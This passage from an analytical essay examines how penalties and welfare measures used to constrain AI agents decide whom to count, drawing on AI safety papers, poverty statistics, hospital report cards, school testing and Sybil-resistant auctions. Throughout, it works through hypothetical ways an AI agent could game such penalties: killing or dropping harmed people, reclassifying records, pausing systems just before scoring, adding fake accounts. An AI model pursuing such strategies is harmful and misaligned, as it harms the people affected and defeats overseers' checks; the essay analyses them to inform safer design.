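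The agent also gains most by dropping the weakest person. Dropping someone with 2 bits raises P by 0.415. If that person has first fallen to 0 bits, dropping her raises P by 1.222, about three times as much.

The 2026 paper proves a strong protection for people with very little power. With ξ = 1, if one person falls from 1 bit to 0, no gain to another person who had 1 bit can make up for the loss. With ξ = 3, even gains to seven such people can't make up for it. As ξ grows, the measure gets closer to a worst-off rule. But the proof compares situations that contain the same people. Suppose ξ = 1 and there are two people with 1 bit each, so P is 0. If one of them loses her last choice, P falls to −0.585. If she then drops out of the set, P rises to 1.

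### What the power papers leave open

Both papers treat the set of humans as given. The results about people joining and leaving come from applying the formula to a changing set, which Heitzig and Potham don't do in their analysis of the agent's behaviour. If the set never changes and a dead person stays in it at 0 bits, killing someone who has any power lowers P. The formula does allow for different numbers of people, since the axiom about an all-powerful newcomer compares a group with a larger one. Anyone who built such an agent would still have to decide how to update the set.

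Heitzig and Potham wrote in the earlier paper that issues of population ethics and who counts as human "might arise", and in the later one that they "are likely to arise", but both times only in very large contexts. The four-person example suggests that a small setting is enough if the software redraws its list from whoever is present.

Using P as a limit doesn't remove the incentive. Heitzig and Potham suggest letting an agent pursue its task only in ways that keep human power from falling in the long run. A simpler limit would require P to stay at 0 or above. Dropping one of the four people raises P to 0.415, which leaves the agent room to harm the others. It could cut each remaining person's attainable goals from four to three, and P would be exactly 0 again.

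Dividing the sum by the number of people would remove the reward for dropping someone of average power. Four people with 2 bits each would then score 2, and so would three. But dilution would return. If one of the four fell to 0 bits, the score would drop to 1.19, and adding twelve people with 2 bits each would raise it to 1.75. This version also breaks the axiom about all-powerful newcomers, since adding such a person would raise the score.

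Heitzig and Potham's only experiment so far doesn't test how the measure combines people, because it included only one person, so P is that person's power multiplied by ξ. In 2025 they trained a simulated robot in a small grid with a human behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, open the door and move out of the way, although nobody had told it where the human wanted to go. The 2026 paper leaves further tests to a follow-up and calls for independent attempts to find faults in the whole approach.

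*When Empowerment Disempowers* (2025) studies what happens to people outside the set. An AI agent tries to increase one user's empowerment, a related measure of how much a person's actions can affect the world, while other people act in the same environment. The agent can reduce these bystanders' empowerment without malice, because its objective doesn't include them. An agent that gained by dropping someone from its list could therefore go on to harm her further, since her losses would no longer affect its score.

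## Does someone who ceases to exist count as a loss?

In the earlier tables, A's departure wiped out her loss because the software counted only whoever was present. That was one choice among several. When a stakeholder dies, or when somebody deletes an AI system that counts as one, the designer has to decide what number goes into the penalty, if any. (Someone who never comes to exist is a separate problem, since she has no earlier welfare to lose.)

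The software has four main options. It can drop A from the counted set, score her welfare at zero, keep her welfare at its last value, or penalize the robot for the loss of A's baseline prospects, meaning all the welfare she would still have had in the baseline. The table shows the total penalty in the house if A would otherwise have stayed at 10.

| Treatment of A | The robot injures A, who survives with 2 | The robot injures A, who then dies | The robot kills A outright |
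|---|---|---|---|
| Drop her | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Score her at zero | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Keep her last value | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Charge for her baseline prospects | 8 | 10 | 10 |

If the software stops counting people who die, the robot can cancel the penalty for an injury to A by killing her. Keeping her last value in the calculation removes that incentive, but then killing a healthy person adds no penalty. It also freezes A's loss at the moment of her death, so if her injury was going to get worse, the robot gets a smaller penalty if she dies early.

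The second and fourth rows agree only because zero happens to be the right number here for having no future.

### Hibbard's average over a fixed set

Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, worked through most of these options for a very powerful AI agent that learns what people value. In his design, a first system only observes people and builds a model of them and their surroundings. A second system acts. It asks the modelled people to rate possible futures from 0 to 1, with parents or guardians answering for small children, and scores each future by the average:

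sum over D of each person's rating ÷ number of people in D

Hibbard saw that the agent could raise this average by altering people so that they gave higher ratings. He therefore uses the ratings people would give as they are now, not after the agent has altered them. For a similar reason, D, the set of humans whose ratings are averaged, contains only those who exist when the agent makes its decision. If it contained whoever existed in the future being rated, the agent would have a motive to create humans who are easy to please. Fixing D also fixes the denominator, so the agent can't dilute the average by adding people.

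D has to change over time, because people are born and die. Hibbard thinks the agent's definition should include periodic updates to its picture of human values, whether or not the agent's current objective favours them. He warns that simply removing the dead from D could lead the agent to cause the deaths of people who give low ratings.

Suppose three people each give a rating of 0.9 and a fourth, who is miserable, gives 0.1. The average is 0.7, and it rises to 0.9 if the fourth person dies and drops out of the average. Hibbard considers removing people only after they have died, before the agent's next decision. He accepts that this wouldn't motivate killing, but rejects it as inconsistent with choosing actions to maximise expected utility. Instead, he gives a rating of 0 to anyone the model predicts will be dead when the rating is due.

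In the example, the fourth person's death then lowers the average from 0.7 to 0.675. Zero is the bottom of Hibbard's scale, so dying can't raise anyone's rating. But the fall is small, and the average ends up above 0.7 if her death lets the agent raise the other three to 0.95.

Hibbard also tried replacing the average with the lowest rating, following the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that inequalities should benefit the least well-off. This creates a dilemma when the person with the lowest rating is about to die. If the software scores her at zero or at her last value after her death, her rating keeps the minimum low, making it difficult or impossible for the agent to raise the score by helping anyone. If the software removes her or gives her a higher value, the agent may have a reason to bring about her death.

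His compromise is to average a function f of the ratings, where f rises steeply at low ratings and more gently at high ones. With a square root as f, the example scores 0.79 while all four people are alive. After the fourth person's death it scores 0.71, and raising the other three to a perfect 1 brings it only to 0.75. The agent no longer gains by killing her, and it still has a reason to help everyone. No choice of f protects a living person who gives a rating of 0, because she scores the same as a dead one.

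### Where is zero?

The zero point is the welfare value assigned to someone who doesn't exist or has no future. Hibbard's zero point works as well as it does because no living person can score below it, but many reward functions have no such lower limit.

In the kitchen example from Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, every action subtracts one point, so a cook who needs ten steps to make dinner has a value of −10. They define a terminal state as one that nobody can leave and that brings no further reward. If the software treats a dead cook as being in a terminal state, her value is 0, and her death counts as an improvement of 10.

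Under equation 2, the AI agent would gain by killing her. Equation 4 takes the lower of her final value, 0, and her starting value, −10. The result is −10, the same as if she cooks her dinner undisturbed, so her death doesn't count as a loss. This is an inference from the formulas, since the experiments include no deaths and the paper doesn't discuss how to score one.

In the 2021 version of the paper, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues put two agents in the workshop at once, with one key between them. If the first agent leaves with the key, it scores −24 and the second, which can't finish its task, scores −123. If the first returns the key, the scores are −25 and −33. With a caring coefficient of 0.5 for the second agent, the first agent's total is −85.5 for keeping the key and −41.5 for returning it. But if the second agent had ceased to exist at the start and scored 0, the first agent's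 total for keeping the key would be −24, the best of the three.

On this scale, a worst-off rule always resolves Hibbard's dilemma in the more dangerous way. A dead cook scored at 0 can't be the minimum while living cooks have negative values, so giving her that score has the same effect as removing her.

A designer could add 100 to every living cook's value without changing any comparison between states in which the same cooks are alive. The cook at −10 would move to 90, and her death would then count as a loss of 90. So the designer can't tell where the zero point should be from how a reward function ranks outcomes for the living, and needs some other basis for setting it.

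### The mortality paradox in poverty statistics

Standard poverty measures have the same fault, because they cover only the living and so improve whenever a poor person dies. *Too Young to Die* (Baland, Cassan and Decerf, 2021) reports that extreme poverty in Botswana fell from 33.6% to 29.5% of the population between 1990 and 2000, while life expectancy fell from 63.6 years to 45.6.

*Premature Mortality and Poverty Measurement* (Kanbur and Mukherjee, 2003) proposes keeping the dead in the poverty calculation until they would have reached a normal lifespan, such as 80 years. Each dead person gets a made-up income for the missing years. If this income equals her past income, her death leaves measured poverty unchanged, but if it is lower, her death raises measured poverty.

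In one example, the normal lifespan is 100 years, poor people earn exactly enough to subsist, and the dead count as having an income of zero. In the first population, 20% of people are poor and die at 50. In the second, 15% are poor and die at 30. The corrected index is 20% × 0.5 = 10% for the first and 15% × 0.7 = 10.5% for the second. The second population has fewer poor people but a worse index because each of them loses more years.

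Lefebvre, Pestieau and Ponthiere (2012), in *Measuring Poverty Without The Mortality Paradox*, object to counting the dead at their past income. If an epidemic kills poor people who would have preferred to live on as they were, measured poverty stays the same, although the epidemic has made them worse off. Keeping A's last value has the same problem. Lefebvre et al. instead recommend using the welfare-neutral income, at which a person would be indifferent between living on and dying.

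The income assigned to the dead matters more than the decision to include them. Lefebvre and colleagues found that counting the prematurely dead at their previous incomes raised the poverty rate among Belgians aged 60 and over by about one percentage point, while counting them at the welfare-neutral income raised it by six or seven.

If the welfare-neutral income is above the poverty line, the dead no longer count as poor, and deaths among the poor reduce measured poverty again. Lefebvre and colleagues think the paradox hardly matters in that case, because a poor person's life would not be worth living. In *For Shorter or Poorer*, Decerf, Sterck and Hoy (2025) accept that some destitute people might be worse off than dead, but argue that policies can hardly assume that a poor person's death is an improvement.

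The firmer line suits a penalty better because the two errors differ greatly in how much harm they can do. If the designer sets the zero point too low, the AI agent will be too cautious about deaths, perhaps enough to resist a dying patient's wish to stop treatment, but if it is too high, the agent gains by killing anyone whose welfare is below it.

Decerf and colleagues also offer a way to estimate the scale. They asked 20,000 people in seven countries about a drug that would lengthen their lives but whose cost would leave them poor or halve their household's income. The mean and median answers implied that losing a year of life is as bad as spending one to two years in poverty, with a main estimate of 1.33 years. On the main estimate, if a comfortable year scores 10 and a year of being dead scores 0, a year in poverty scores 2.5. Answers to hypothetical questions about income give a designer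 only a rough guide to other kinds of harm.

An exact figure for how bad being dead is compared with poverty isn't always necessary. *A Transparent Index of Well Being Accounting for Mortality* (Baland, Cassan and Decerf, 2023) compares a society where people can expect 57 years out of poverty and 3 in it with one where they can expect 58 years out of poverty and 10 in it. The second is better as long as poverty is no worse than being dead.

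### Adding a separate charge for deaths

An index that averages over the living and adds a penalty for each death can still treat a death as an improvement, as a 2021 paper by Baland and colleagues shows. Their example has two babies who are not poor and two one-year-olds who are. The index gives half its weight to the share of living people who are poor and half to the share of all four who have died. It starts at 0.25. If one poor child dies, it rises to 0.29, but if the other dies as well, it falls back to 0.25 because the second death removes the last poor person from the average over the living.

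They solve this by dividing both numbers by the same total, which includes the dead, and by giving a lost year at least as much weight as a year in poverty. In a penalty, this means keeping the dead in both the sum and the denominator.

The timing of the penalty also matters. Baland and colleagues describe one index that records each lost year as it passes and another that records them all at the time of death. If someone dies with 40 years ahead of her, the first index counts one lost year annually for 40 years, and the second counts all 40 at once. A robot that causes her death and is switched off two years later would be penalized for only two of those years under the first method, so a penalty needs to use the second.

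Both indexes stop counting a death as premature above a chosen age. That may be reasonable for a measure of deprivation, but a penalty with a cut-off at 80 would let the robot kill an 81-year-old resident without penalty. Basing the penalty on baseline prospects avoids the cut-off because it measures how much more life that particular person would have had.

### Deaths the AI agent did not cause

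Suppose D is very old and dies in her sleep. If the baseline is the starting state and the software scores her at zero, the robot receives a penalty of 10 for a death it did not cause. It then has a reason to keep her alive by any means, including treatment she has refused. With the inaction baseline, which Krakovna and colleagues use to prevent such interference, her loss is zero because she would have died anyway. If the robot's carelessness brings her death forward by a month, her loss is that month of life.

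But this baseline also allows offsetting, as with the rescued vase. Suppose C's heart stops and the robot revives her. She would have died without the robot, so killing her afterwards adds no loss under this baseline. A stepwise baseline protects C, but it can miss a delayed harm such as a slow poison unless the software predicts the death when the robot gives the dose.

Where the software can't tell who caused a particular death, it could compare the number of deaths with the normal rate. Baland and colleagues mention estimates of "missing" people that work this way. If an apartment block normally has four deaths a year and seven occur, the excess is three. A penalty based on this excess can miss killings that are offset by lives saved. If a robot prevented three deaths by reminding people to take their medicine and caused three others, the total would still be four.

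### Leaving, pausing and deleting

B takes a job in another town and moves out. If the software treats her absence like a death, the robot receives a penalty of 10, which gives it a reason to lock her in. Kanbur and Mukherjee tentatively suggest filling in an emigrant's missing years at the poverty line, so that income while away doesn't affect the measure. The equivalent here is to fill in B's baseline value, which makes her loss zero.

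That works for B but not for A, who has lost 8. If A's loss also goes to zero when she leaves, the robot gains by making the house so unpleasant that she chooses to go. It would be better to keep tracking her welfare after she leaves and compare it with what it would have been without the robot. If she moves to a worse flat and her welfare is 7, when it would have stayed at 10 without the robot, the loss is 3. B would have taken the job anyway, so B's loss is still zero. If nobody can find out how A is doing, the software can keep her last recorded loss of 8. Keeping the last recorded loss would miss the large loss caused by a death, but a departure causes no such loss unless the robot drove her somewhere much worse.

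None of these authors discusses pausing or deleting an AI system that counts as a stakeholder, but the definition of a terminal state suggests an answer. Suppose the system can expect 10 units of welfare from its future. Deleting it with no backup puts it in a state it can never leave, so the loss is 10. A paused system can still resume, so if a restart is certain and its prospects are just as good, the loss may be zero. With the same prospects but an 80% chance of a restart, the expected loss is 2.

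With a discount factor of 0.9 a month, a six-month pause cuts the value from 10 to 5.3, even if the system experiences nothing during the pause and misses nothing it cares about. The designer therefore has to decide whether to count delay itself as a harm.

An AI agent could also achieve the effect of deleting a system by pausing it repeatedly. If the agent extends the pause one month at a time, and the software assumes each time that the system will restart when the month ends, the penalty never includes the full loss of 10. To prevent this, the software would have to estimate the chance of a restart from the agent's whole plan. And if the counted set includes only running systems, the agent can pause the ones it has harmed just before the software computes the penalty, then restart them.

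## Can an AI agent leave people out of the count without touching them?

An AI agent can get a stakeholder out of the count without removing or pausing her if it can influence who counts or choose where and when its harm falls.

Suppose the household software counts residents, and the robot also keeps the household records. A has lost 8 units of welfare. If the robot changes her entry from "resident" to "guest", the total penalty falls from 8 to 0 and the average penalty from 2 to 0. A still lives in the same room, and her welfare is still 2.

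Which exclusions lower the penalty depends on the formula. Under a total penalty or a fixed denominator, excluding anyone with a loss lowers it. Under an average penalty, excluding someone lowers it only if that person has lost more than the average. If A has lost 8, B has lost 1 and two other people have lost nothing, the average is 9 ÷ 4 = 2.25. Excluding A reduces it to 0.33, but excluding B raises it to 2.67. An average penalty therefore gives the robot a reason to exclude the people it has harmed most and keep everyone else.

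### How a count can miss people

Harm can cross a geographic boundary. The fumes from varnishing the floor do a total of 8 in harm to the four residents. If the robot blows the fumes into the courtyard instead, they reach six neighbours and do 3 in harm to each. The total harm rises from 8 to 18, but the penalty falls to 0 because the software counts only residents. Boundaries in time work the same way, so a penalty that covers one month misses the harm from a cheap floor that starts to splinter in the second.

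A register can also go out of date. If a lodger moves in on the 3rd and the software updates its list on the 1st of each month, the robot can do its noisiest work outside her door for four weeks without penalty. It doesn't have to falsify anything, and it has an incentive not to find out who has moved in.

Sometimes a learned model decides who is a stakeholder, for example by recognising people in camera images. If the model often fails to recognise people under blankets, noisy work brings smaller penalties when people are asleep, so the robot can learn to do it at night. Multiplying each loss by the probability that the model has found a stakeholder avoids a sharp cut-off, but the robot still gets a smaller penalty if that probability falls. A loss of 8 adds 7.2 to the penalty at a probability of 0.9, but only 2.4 at 0.3.

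Taking the decision away from the AI agent removes some of these incentives. Hibbard, for instance, would let the set's current members decide who joins, though they may have their own reasons to keep others out.

### Telling exclusion from evacuation

A smaller count is sometimes a good sign. Suppose a robot has to demolish a building with four people inside, each of whom would lose 10. If it gets them out first, each loses only 1, from spending an hour in the cold. The software counts only registered occupants who are inside the building, so the penalty falls to 0. It also falls to 0 if the robot removes the four people from the register and demolishes the building with them inside.

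To separate the two cases, the designer can make a list, before the robot acts, of everyone whom any available plan might affect, and then keep that list fixed. For each plan, the designer adds up the losses of everyone on the list, wherever they are and however the records classify them.

| Plan | Penalty | Losses on the fixed list |
|---|---|---|
| Demolish with four registered people inside | 40 | 40 |
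| Evacuate them, then demolish | 0 | 4 |
| Strike them off the register, then demolish | 0 | 40 |

If the penalty covered everyone at first, then

fall in penalty = fall in losses on the fixed list + losses that the penalty no longer covers

For the evacuation, 40 = 36 + 4, so nearly all of the fall is a real reduction in harm, although the penalty should still include the hour in the cold. For the change to the register, 40 = 0 + 40, so none of the fall is a real reduction in harm.

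The list has to include people outside the counted set. A list of only the residents would show the varnish fumes falling from 8 to 0, and the plan would pass the test. With the neighbours on the list, losses rise by 10. The test also needs someone other than the robot to draw up the list, and a way to keep track of the people on it.

### Surgeons and their patients

In *Is More Information Better?* (2002), Dranove, Kessler and colleagues used a similar comparison to study heart surgery. In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass patients, and in 1992 it added rates for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania started in November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons can often see risks that such adjustments miss. A surgeon could therefore improve the published figure by operating better or by choosing healthier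 patients.

The study used records from 1987 to 1994 from Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, to compare bypass patients with heart-attack patients. Surgeons can choose who has a bypass, which is usually a planned operation, but they have little control over who arrives with a heart attack, so heart-attack patients serve as the fixed list. Dranove and colleagues then compared changes in the two states with changes elsewhere, using hospital spending in the previous year to measure how ill patients already were.

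After the report cards were introduced, deaths within a year among bypass patients fell by about 1 percentage point relative to other states. But these patients had also become healthier. Their previous spending had fallen by about 4% to 5% relative to other states, and heart-attack patients showed no such fall.

Among heart-attack patients who had been in hospital the year before, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%, and repeat heart attacks rose by about 0.5 points, from a base of 5.5%. Deaths in this group rose by 0.8 points under one assumption about when the report cards took effect, but did not rise significantly under another.

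A death rate is an average, so adding healthy patients (dilution) lowers it, as does dropping sick ones (exclusion). Dranove and colleagues found dilution in their main comparison. Heart-attack patients became 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points more likely to have a bypass, and all of the extra operations went to healthier people. When they compared the two states only with three neighbouring states, they also found exclusion, with sicker patients about 1 percentage point less likely to have a bypass.

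Surveys of doctors suggest that they select patients. Dranove and colleagues cite one in which 63% of heart surgeons said that report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates. *Publication of mortality data affects angioplasty rates* (Robeznieks, 2005) describes a New York survey about angioplasty, a less invasive way to open blocked arteries. Almost 80% of the cardiologists who responded said that published death rates had influenced their decisions about high-risk patients.

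Peterson, DeLong and colleagues (1998), however, found no evidence that New York's elderly patients had less access to bypass surgery. According to California Healthline's *CARDIAC CARE*, they examined Medicare data from 1987 to 1992 and found no increase in elderly New Yorkers going to other states for the operation. Bypass patients' risk before surgery was rising, yet their results improved faster than the national average.

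Dranove and colleagues reply that earlier studies looked only at people who had surgery, not at everyone who might have needed it. That is a good answer to the fall in deaths, but it doesn't explain why Peterson and colleagues found patients' risk rising. Dranove and colleagues also use a crude measure of illness, hospital spending in the previous year, which was zero for about 70% of heart-attack patients. When they allowed New York and Pennsylvania to have their own trend over time, the changes in treatment disappeared but the worse outcomes remained. The evidence that sicker patients did worse is therefore stronger than the evidence that selection was the cause.

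The report cards also had a benefit, because sicker patients increasingly went to teaching hospitals, which may have been better at treating them. The study covers at most the first four years, and Dranove and colleagues accept that the long-run effects could be positive. They suggest reporting on everyone with a given illness instead of everyone who has a given operation, so that surgeons' choice of patients no longer determines who counts.

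### Schools and their pupils

In 1996–97, Florida began using a new test to identify weak schools. The scores of pupils in most disability categories didn't count towards a school's result. In *Accountability, Ability and Disability*, Figlio and Getzler (2002) used more than four million yearly records, covering pupils in six large counties from 1991 to 1999, to examine whether the same pupil became more likely to be in an exempt category once testing began.

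Figlio and Getzler's simplest estimate was an increase of 5.6 percentage points in the share of pupils in an exempt category, which averaged 8.9%. The test can't account for all of that increase, because the share had already risen from 7.3% to 8.8% in the years before it. When they allowed for a general trend, the estimated effect on better-off pupils fell from 3.6 points to 1. The additional effect on low-income pupils stayed at about 3.9 points, but it was only 1.6 points in the two counties with the best data when they allowed for a separate trend in each income group.

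The timing is more convincing evidence, because fourth grade was the first year in which scores had consequences for the school. Schools newly placed 3.8% of low-income pupils in an exempt category between third and fourth grade, up from 3.3%. The share did not change significantly for low-income pupils in other elementary grades or for better-off pupils in any grade. Pupils with low maths scores the year before were also more likely to move into an exempt category, especially in poorer schools.

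Figlio and Getzler acknowledge that some of these pupils may have needed special education all along. Schools can also have financial reasons to classify pupils as disabled, though Florida didn't make major changes to that funding during the study. But Figlio and Getzler cite evidence from elsewhere that makes coincidence less likely. Cullen and Reback used the cut-offs in Texas's school ratings to show that schools there shaped the group of pupils taking the test, and Jacob found that struggling schools in Chicago were the most likely to place weak pupils in special education.

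Vasquez Heilig and Darling-Hammond (2008), in *Accountability Texas-style*, found that elementary schools disproportionately kept low achievers out of the test that determined the schools' ratings, and that the gains on that test did not appear on another test with no such consequences. In high schools, tenth-grade scores rose as more pupils repeated ninth grade or disappeared from school. Holding a pupil back in ninth grade delays her entry into the group that takes the tenth-grade test.

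Education Next's *When Does Accountability Work?* describes a later study that followed Texas pupils into adulthood. Where schools risked falling below the minimum standard, pupils were later more likely to graduate from a four-year college and earned more at 25. Higher-performing schools that wanted a better rating mainly found ways to exempt weak pupils, who were later less likely to finish college and earned less. So a score with exemptions can still lead to real improvement, depending on the pressure schools face and the other options they have.

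A rule against leaving people out can create an incentive to add people who raise the average. The federal No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 tried to stop schools from leaving out pupils with disabilities by making schools count them as a separate group, with the same target as everyone else. Figlio and Getzler predicted that schools would then have a reason to put stronger pupils into that group, such as high achievers with mild dyslexia. If 8 of 20 pupils in the group pass, the rate is 40%. Adding five who pass raises it to 13 of 25, or 52%, even if no pupil has learned more.

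### When a minority leaves

People can also drop out of the count because a system serves them badly. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) studies systems such as speech recognisers, which companies retrain on data from their current users. Training usually minimises the average error, so a small group with an unusual accent has little influence on the result. Its members get worse service and leave, so the next version is trained on even less data from them.

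One of their examples has two groups of users. The right answer is −1 for one group and 1 for the other, and the model has to give everyone the same answer. A user's loss is the square of the distance between the model's answer and the right one. The table applies this rule to different mixes of users.

| Share of users in the larger group | Model's answer | Loss in the larger group | Loss in the smaller group | Average loss of current users |
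|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 60% | −0.2 | 0.64 | 1.44 | 0.96 |
| 90% | −0.8 | 0.04 | 3.24 | 0.36 |
| 100% | −1 | 0 | 4, for anyone who comes back | 0 |

The average improves in every row while the smaller group's loss grows. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that, if people leave at a certain rate as their losses rise, the equal split is unstable and any small imbalance grows. This can happen without anyone intending it, because each version of the model fits only the people who are still there. An AI agent that plans ahead would also have an incentive to drive the minority away, because it could gain from their leaving.

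One proposal is to train the model for the worst mix of users within a certain distance of the current mix. In practice, this ignores users whose loss is below a threshold and gives extra weight to large losses. In a simulation where ordinary training usually began to fail one group after about 300 rounds, this method kept that group's accuracy at about 80%.

Hashimoto and colleagues also tested text autocomplete on tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. A thousand online workers copied tweets using different versions of the system, then said how satisfied they were and whether they would keep using it. For the African-American English tweets, the new method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share who said they would keep using the system from 0.7 to 0.85. Scores for the other tweets fell slightly. The researchers simulated later departures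 from these answers, so the experiment doesn't show a minority actually leaving. They also warn that an adversary could create a group with high losses that looks like a neglected minority.

Later work has mostly extended the theory. *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) adapts the worst-case method to data that change in response to the model. *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025) models groups that grow or shrink with the accuracy they receive. *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (2024) shows that repeated retraining can settle into a stable but unfair state, including when it starts with groups of 70% and 30% in one example.

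Good intentions don't reliably prevent this. *Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Multi-Agent Selection with Positive Reinforcement* (2024) considers institutions that choose applicants one after another, where only the best admitted applicants inspire others like them to apply. If the first institution admits extra minority applicants, the later ones have fewer top minority candidates to choose from. The minority then has fewer role models, and its share of applicants can fall towards zero. According to *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026), a central finding of this research is that enforcing fairness at every round may fail to produce it over time, and may even harm the disadvantaged group.

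### Language models that weigh stakeholders

Designers increasingly use a language model as a judge to score another model's answers. When an answer affects several people, the judge has to give each of them a weight for how much they matter. As with the caring coefficients, a weight of zero excludes a person.

In *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how stable these weights are. They took 60 travel plans for groups of two, three, five or eight people and made 55 versions of each, changing the wording, order or layout but not the content. They asked Google's Gemini 3 Flash to give each traveller a weight and a satisfaction score. The weights should have stayed the same across versions of a plan, since the travellers and their needs did not change.

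| Number of travellers | Variation in weights (standard deviation ÷ mean) | Average effect on the score | Range of effects on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.050 | 2.6% | 18.2% |
| 3 | 0.066 | 9.4% | 51.4% |
| 5 | 0.067 | 10.7% | 61.4% |
| 8 | 0.106 | 14.4% | 81.2% |

The last two columns are percentages of the typical spread (standard deviation) in scores between versions of the same plan. Small changes in weight can matter a lot when some travellers are happy and others are not, but on average they explain only 2% to 7% of the variation in scores.

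The study doesn't test exclusion, because every version keeps the same travellers. The judge also doesn't always give less weight to the people who are worst off. In one plan for five people, it gave the two least satisfied travellers more weight than usual, which lowered the score by 0.69 on a ten-point scale.

With the judge's usual weights, the same plan scores about 4.4. Dropping the least satisfied traveller and sharing her weight among the others in proportion to their own weights would raise the score to about 5.4, with no change to the trip. If an AI agent writes the plans and the judge's weights depend on the wording, training could reward descriptions that reduce the weight given to the people the plan serves worst. Zheng and colleagues didn't look for this behaviour, but they found that training on the judge's overall scores reduced a measure of fairness between travellers from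 48.1 to 46.4, while average satisfaction rose.

To fix this, they set the weights from the travellers' requirements before the judge sees any plan, and give more weight to people whose needs are harder to meet. Training with these weights raised fairness to 49.8 and produced the highest satisfaction of the methods they tested. The wording of a plan can no longer change anyone's weight, but someone still has to decide which travellers to list. The weights also add up to one, so adding travellers can still make one traveller's loss count for less.

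## What happens when one party can appear as many?

Software often counts accounts because it has no direct way to count people. Suppose the household software treats each registered account as a resident, and A has two accounts. It then lists five residents, although only four people live in the house. Economists call it false-name manipulation when someone takes part in a system several times under invented identities. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack, and the invented identities Sybils.

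*Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) gives the example of a website that publishes a product's average rating. One user with enough email addresses can push that average almost anywhere on the scale. False residents who report no loss can lower an average penalty in the same way.

### Auctions and votes under false names

*The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) studies auctions that sell several goods at once. Under the standard rule, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, each winner pays the amount by which her presence reduces the value that the other bidders get. If nobody can use false names, bidders do best by stating what the goods are worth to them.

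In one of their examples, two bidders, here called Rosa and Tom, compete for two goods. Rosa values each good at 7 and the pair at 14. Tom values the pair at 12 and has no use for one good alone. If Rosa bids under one name, she wins both goods and pays 12, because Tom would have won the pair without her.

Now suppose Rosa bids 7 for one good under her own name and 7 for the other under a false name. Both names win. If either name were absent, Tom would win the pair, which he values at 12. With both present, the other name gets a good worth 7. Each name therefore pays 12 − 7 = 5, and Rosa pays 10 in total instead of 12.

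False names can also make the wrong bidder win. Conitzer and Yokoo describe a bidder who values a pair of goods at $80 and faces a rival who values it at $100. If she bids $80 for each good under a separate name, she wins both and pays $40. Yokoo and colleagues proved that no auction of this kind can both remove every incentive to use false names and always give the goods to the bidders who value them most.

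A false name doesn't have to last long, either. In another of Conitzer and Yokoo's examples, a bidder wins one item under a false name and never pays for it, but that name's bid has already let her win a second item for free under her other name. A false resident would likewise only have to exist when the software computes the penalty.

*On Sybil-Proof Mechanisms* (Pan, Mazorra and colleagues, 2024) looks for rules that resist false names, reward honest bids, treat bidders alike, always hand over the item and charge nothing to anyone who places no value on it. Even with only one item for sale, the only rule that meets all five requirements is the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Lotteries, which an organiser might prefer for fairness, do not meet them. More rules qualify if false names only have to be unprofitable on average when everyone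 else is honest.

The results are worse for voting. *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2008) studies elections between two alternatives. If extra votes are free, the best rule that gives nobody a reason to vote more than once selects the voters' preferred alternative only when they are unanimous. Otherwise, a coin flip decides the winner, even if the count is 100 to 1.

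The result changes if each extra vote has a cost c, on a scale where getting one's preferred alternative is worth 1. When both alternatives have some votes, the best rule is

chance that the leading alternative wins = ½ + c × (its lead in votes), up to a maximum of 1

With c = 0.15, a lead of one vote gives a 65% chance of winning, and a lead of four makes winning certain. An extra vote is never worth more to the voter than it costs to cast. Close results become rare as the electorate grows, so the chance that this rule picks the majority's choice approaches 1.

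Groups can defeat Wagman and Conitzer's rule by sharing the cost of extra votes. In a 2–2 tie, two supporters of one side can each cast one more vote. This raises their chance of winning from 50% to 80%, so each gains 0.3 for a cost of 0.15. Wagman and Conitzer also found the best rule that resists such groups, but it responds much less to the votes than the first rule does. If an extra vote costs 0.1 and each voter has between a one-third and a two-thirds chance of preferring the first alternative, this second rule goes against the majority at least 40% of the time in very large electorates.

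Making identities costly therefore works in voting only because the rule also limits what each extra vote can change. An average penalty has no such limit, so a registration fee that deters dilution after a small harm can be too low to deter it after a large one. With a β of 10, the first false resident in the house lowers the robot's penalty by 4 if the losses add up to 8, and by 16 if they add up to 32.

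### Why only the sum resists splitting

*Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity* examines whether a measure of inequality can stay accurate when people hide their wealth behind several names. A measure here is a continuous function that turns a list of wealths, of any length, into one number. Economists usually want it to have four properties:

- Scale independence: multiplying everyone's wealth by the same positive number changes nothing.
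- Population insensitivity, another name for replication invariance: (5, 10) and (5, 10, 5, 10) get the same score.
- Symmetry: the order of the list doesn't matter.
- The transfer principle: moving wealth from a richer person to a poorer one strictly lowers inequality, provided the giver doesn't end up poorer than the receiver.

The paper adds Sybil-proofness, which means that the score stays the same when people spread their wealth over several identities without changing the total.

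Splitting can raise or lower measured inequality. Suppose two people have 10 each, and one of them divides her money into 9 and 1. The list changes from (10, 10) to (10, 9, 1), and the Gini coefficient, a common measure that is 0 when everyone has the same, rises from 0 to 0.3. The paper derives this increase from the transfer principle, but that principle applies only to lists of equal length. The derivation also requires a measure that gives every equal distribution the same score, as the Gini coefficient does. If the list is instead (5, 10) and the richer person splits evenly, it becomes (5, 5, 5), and the coefficient falls from 0.17 to 0.

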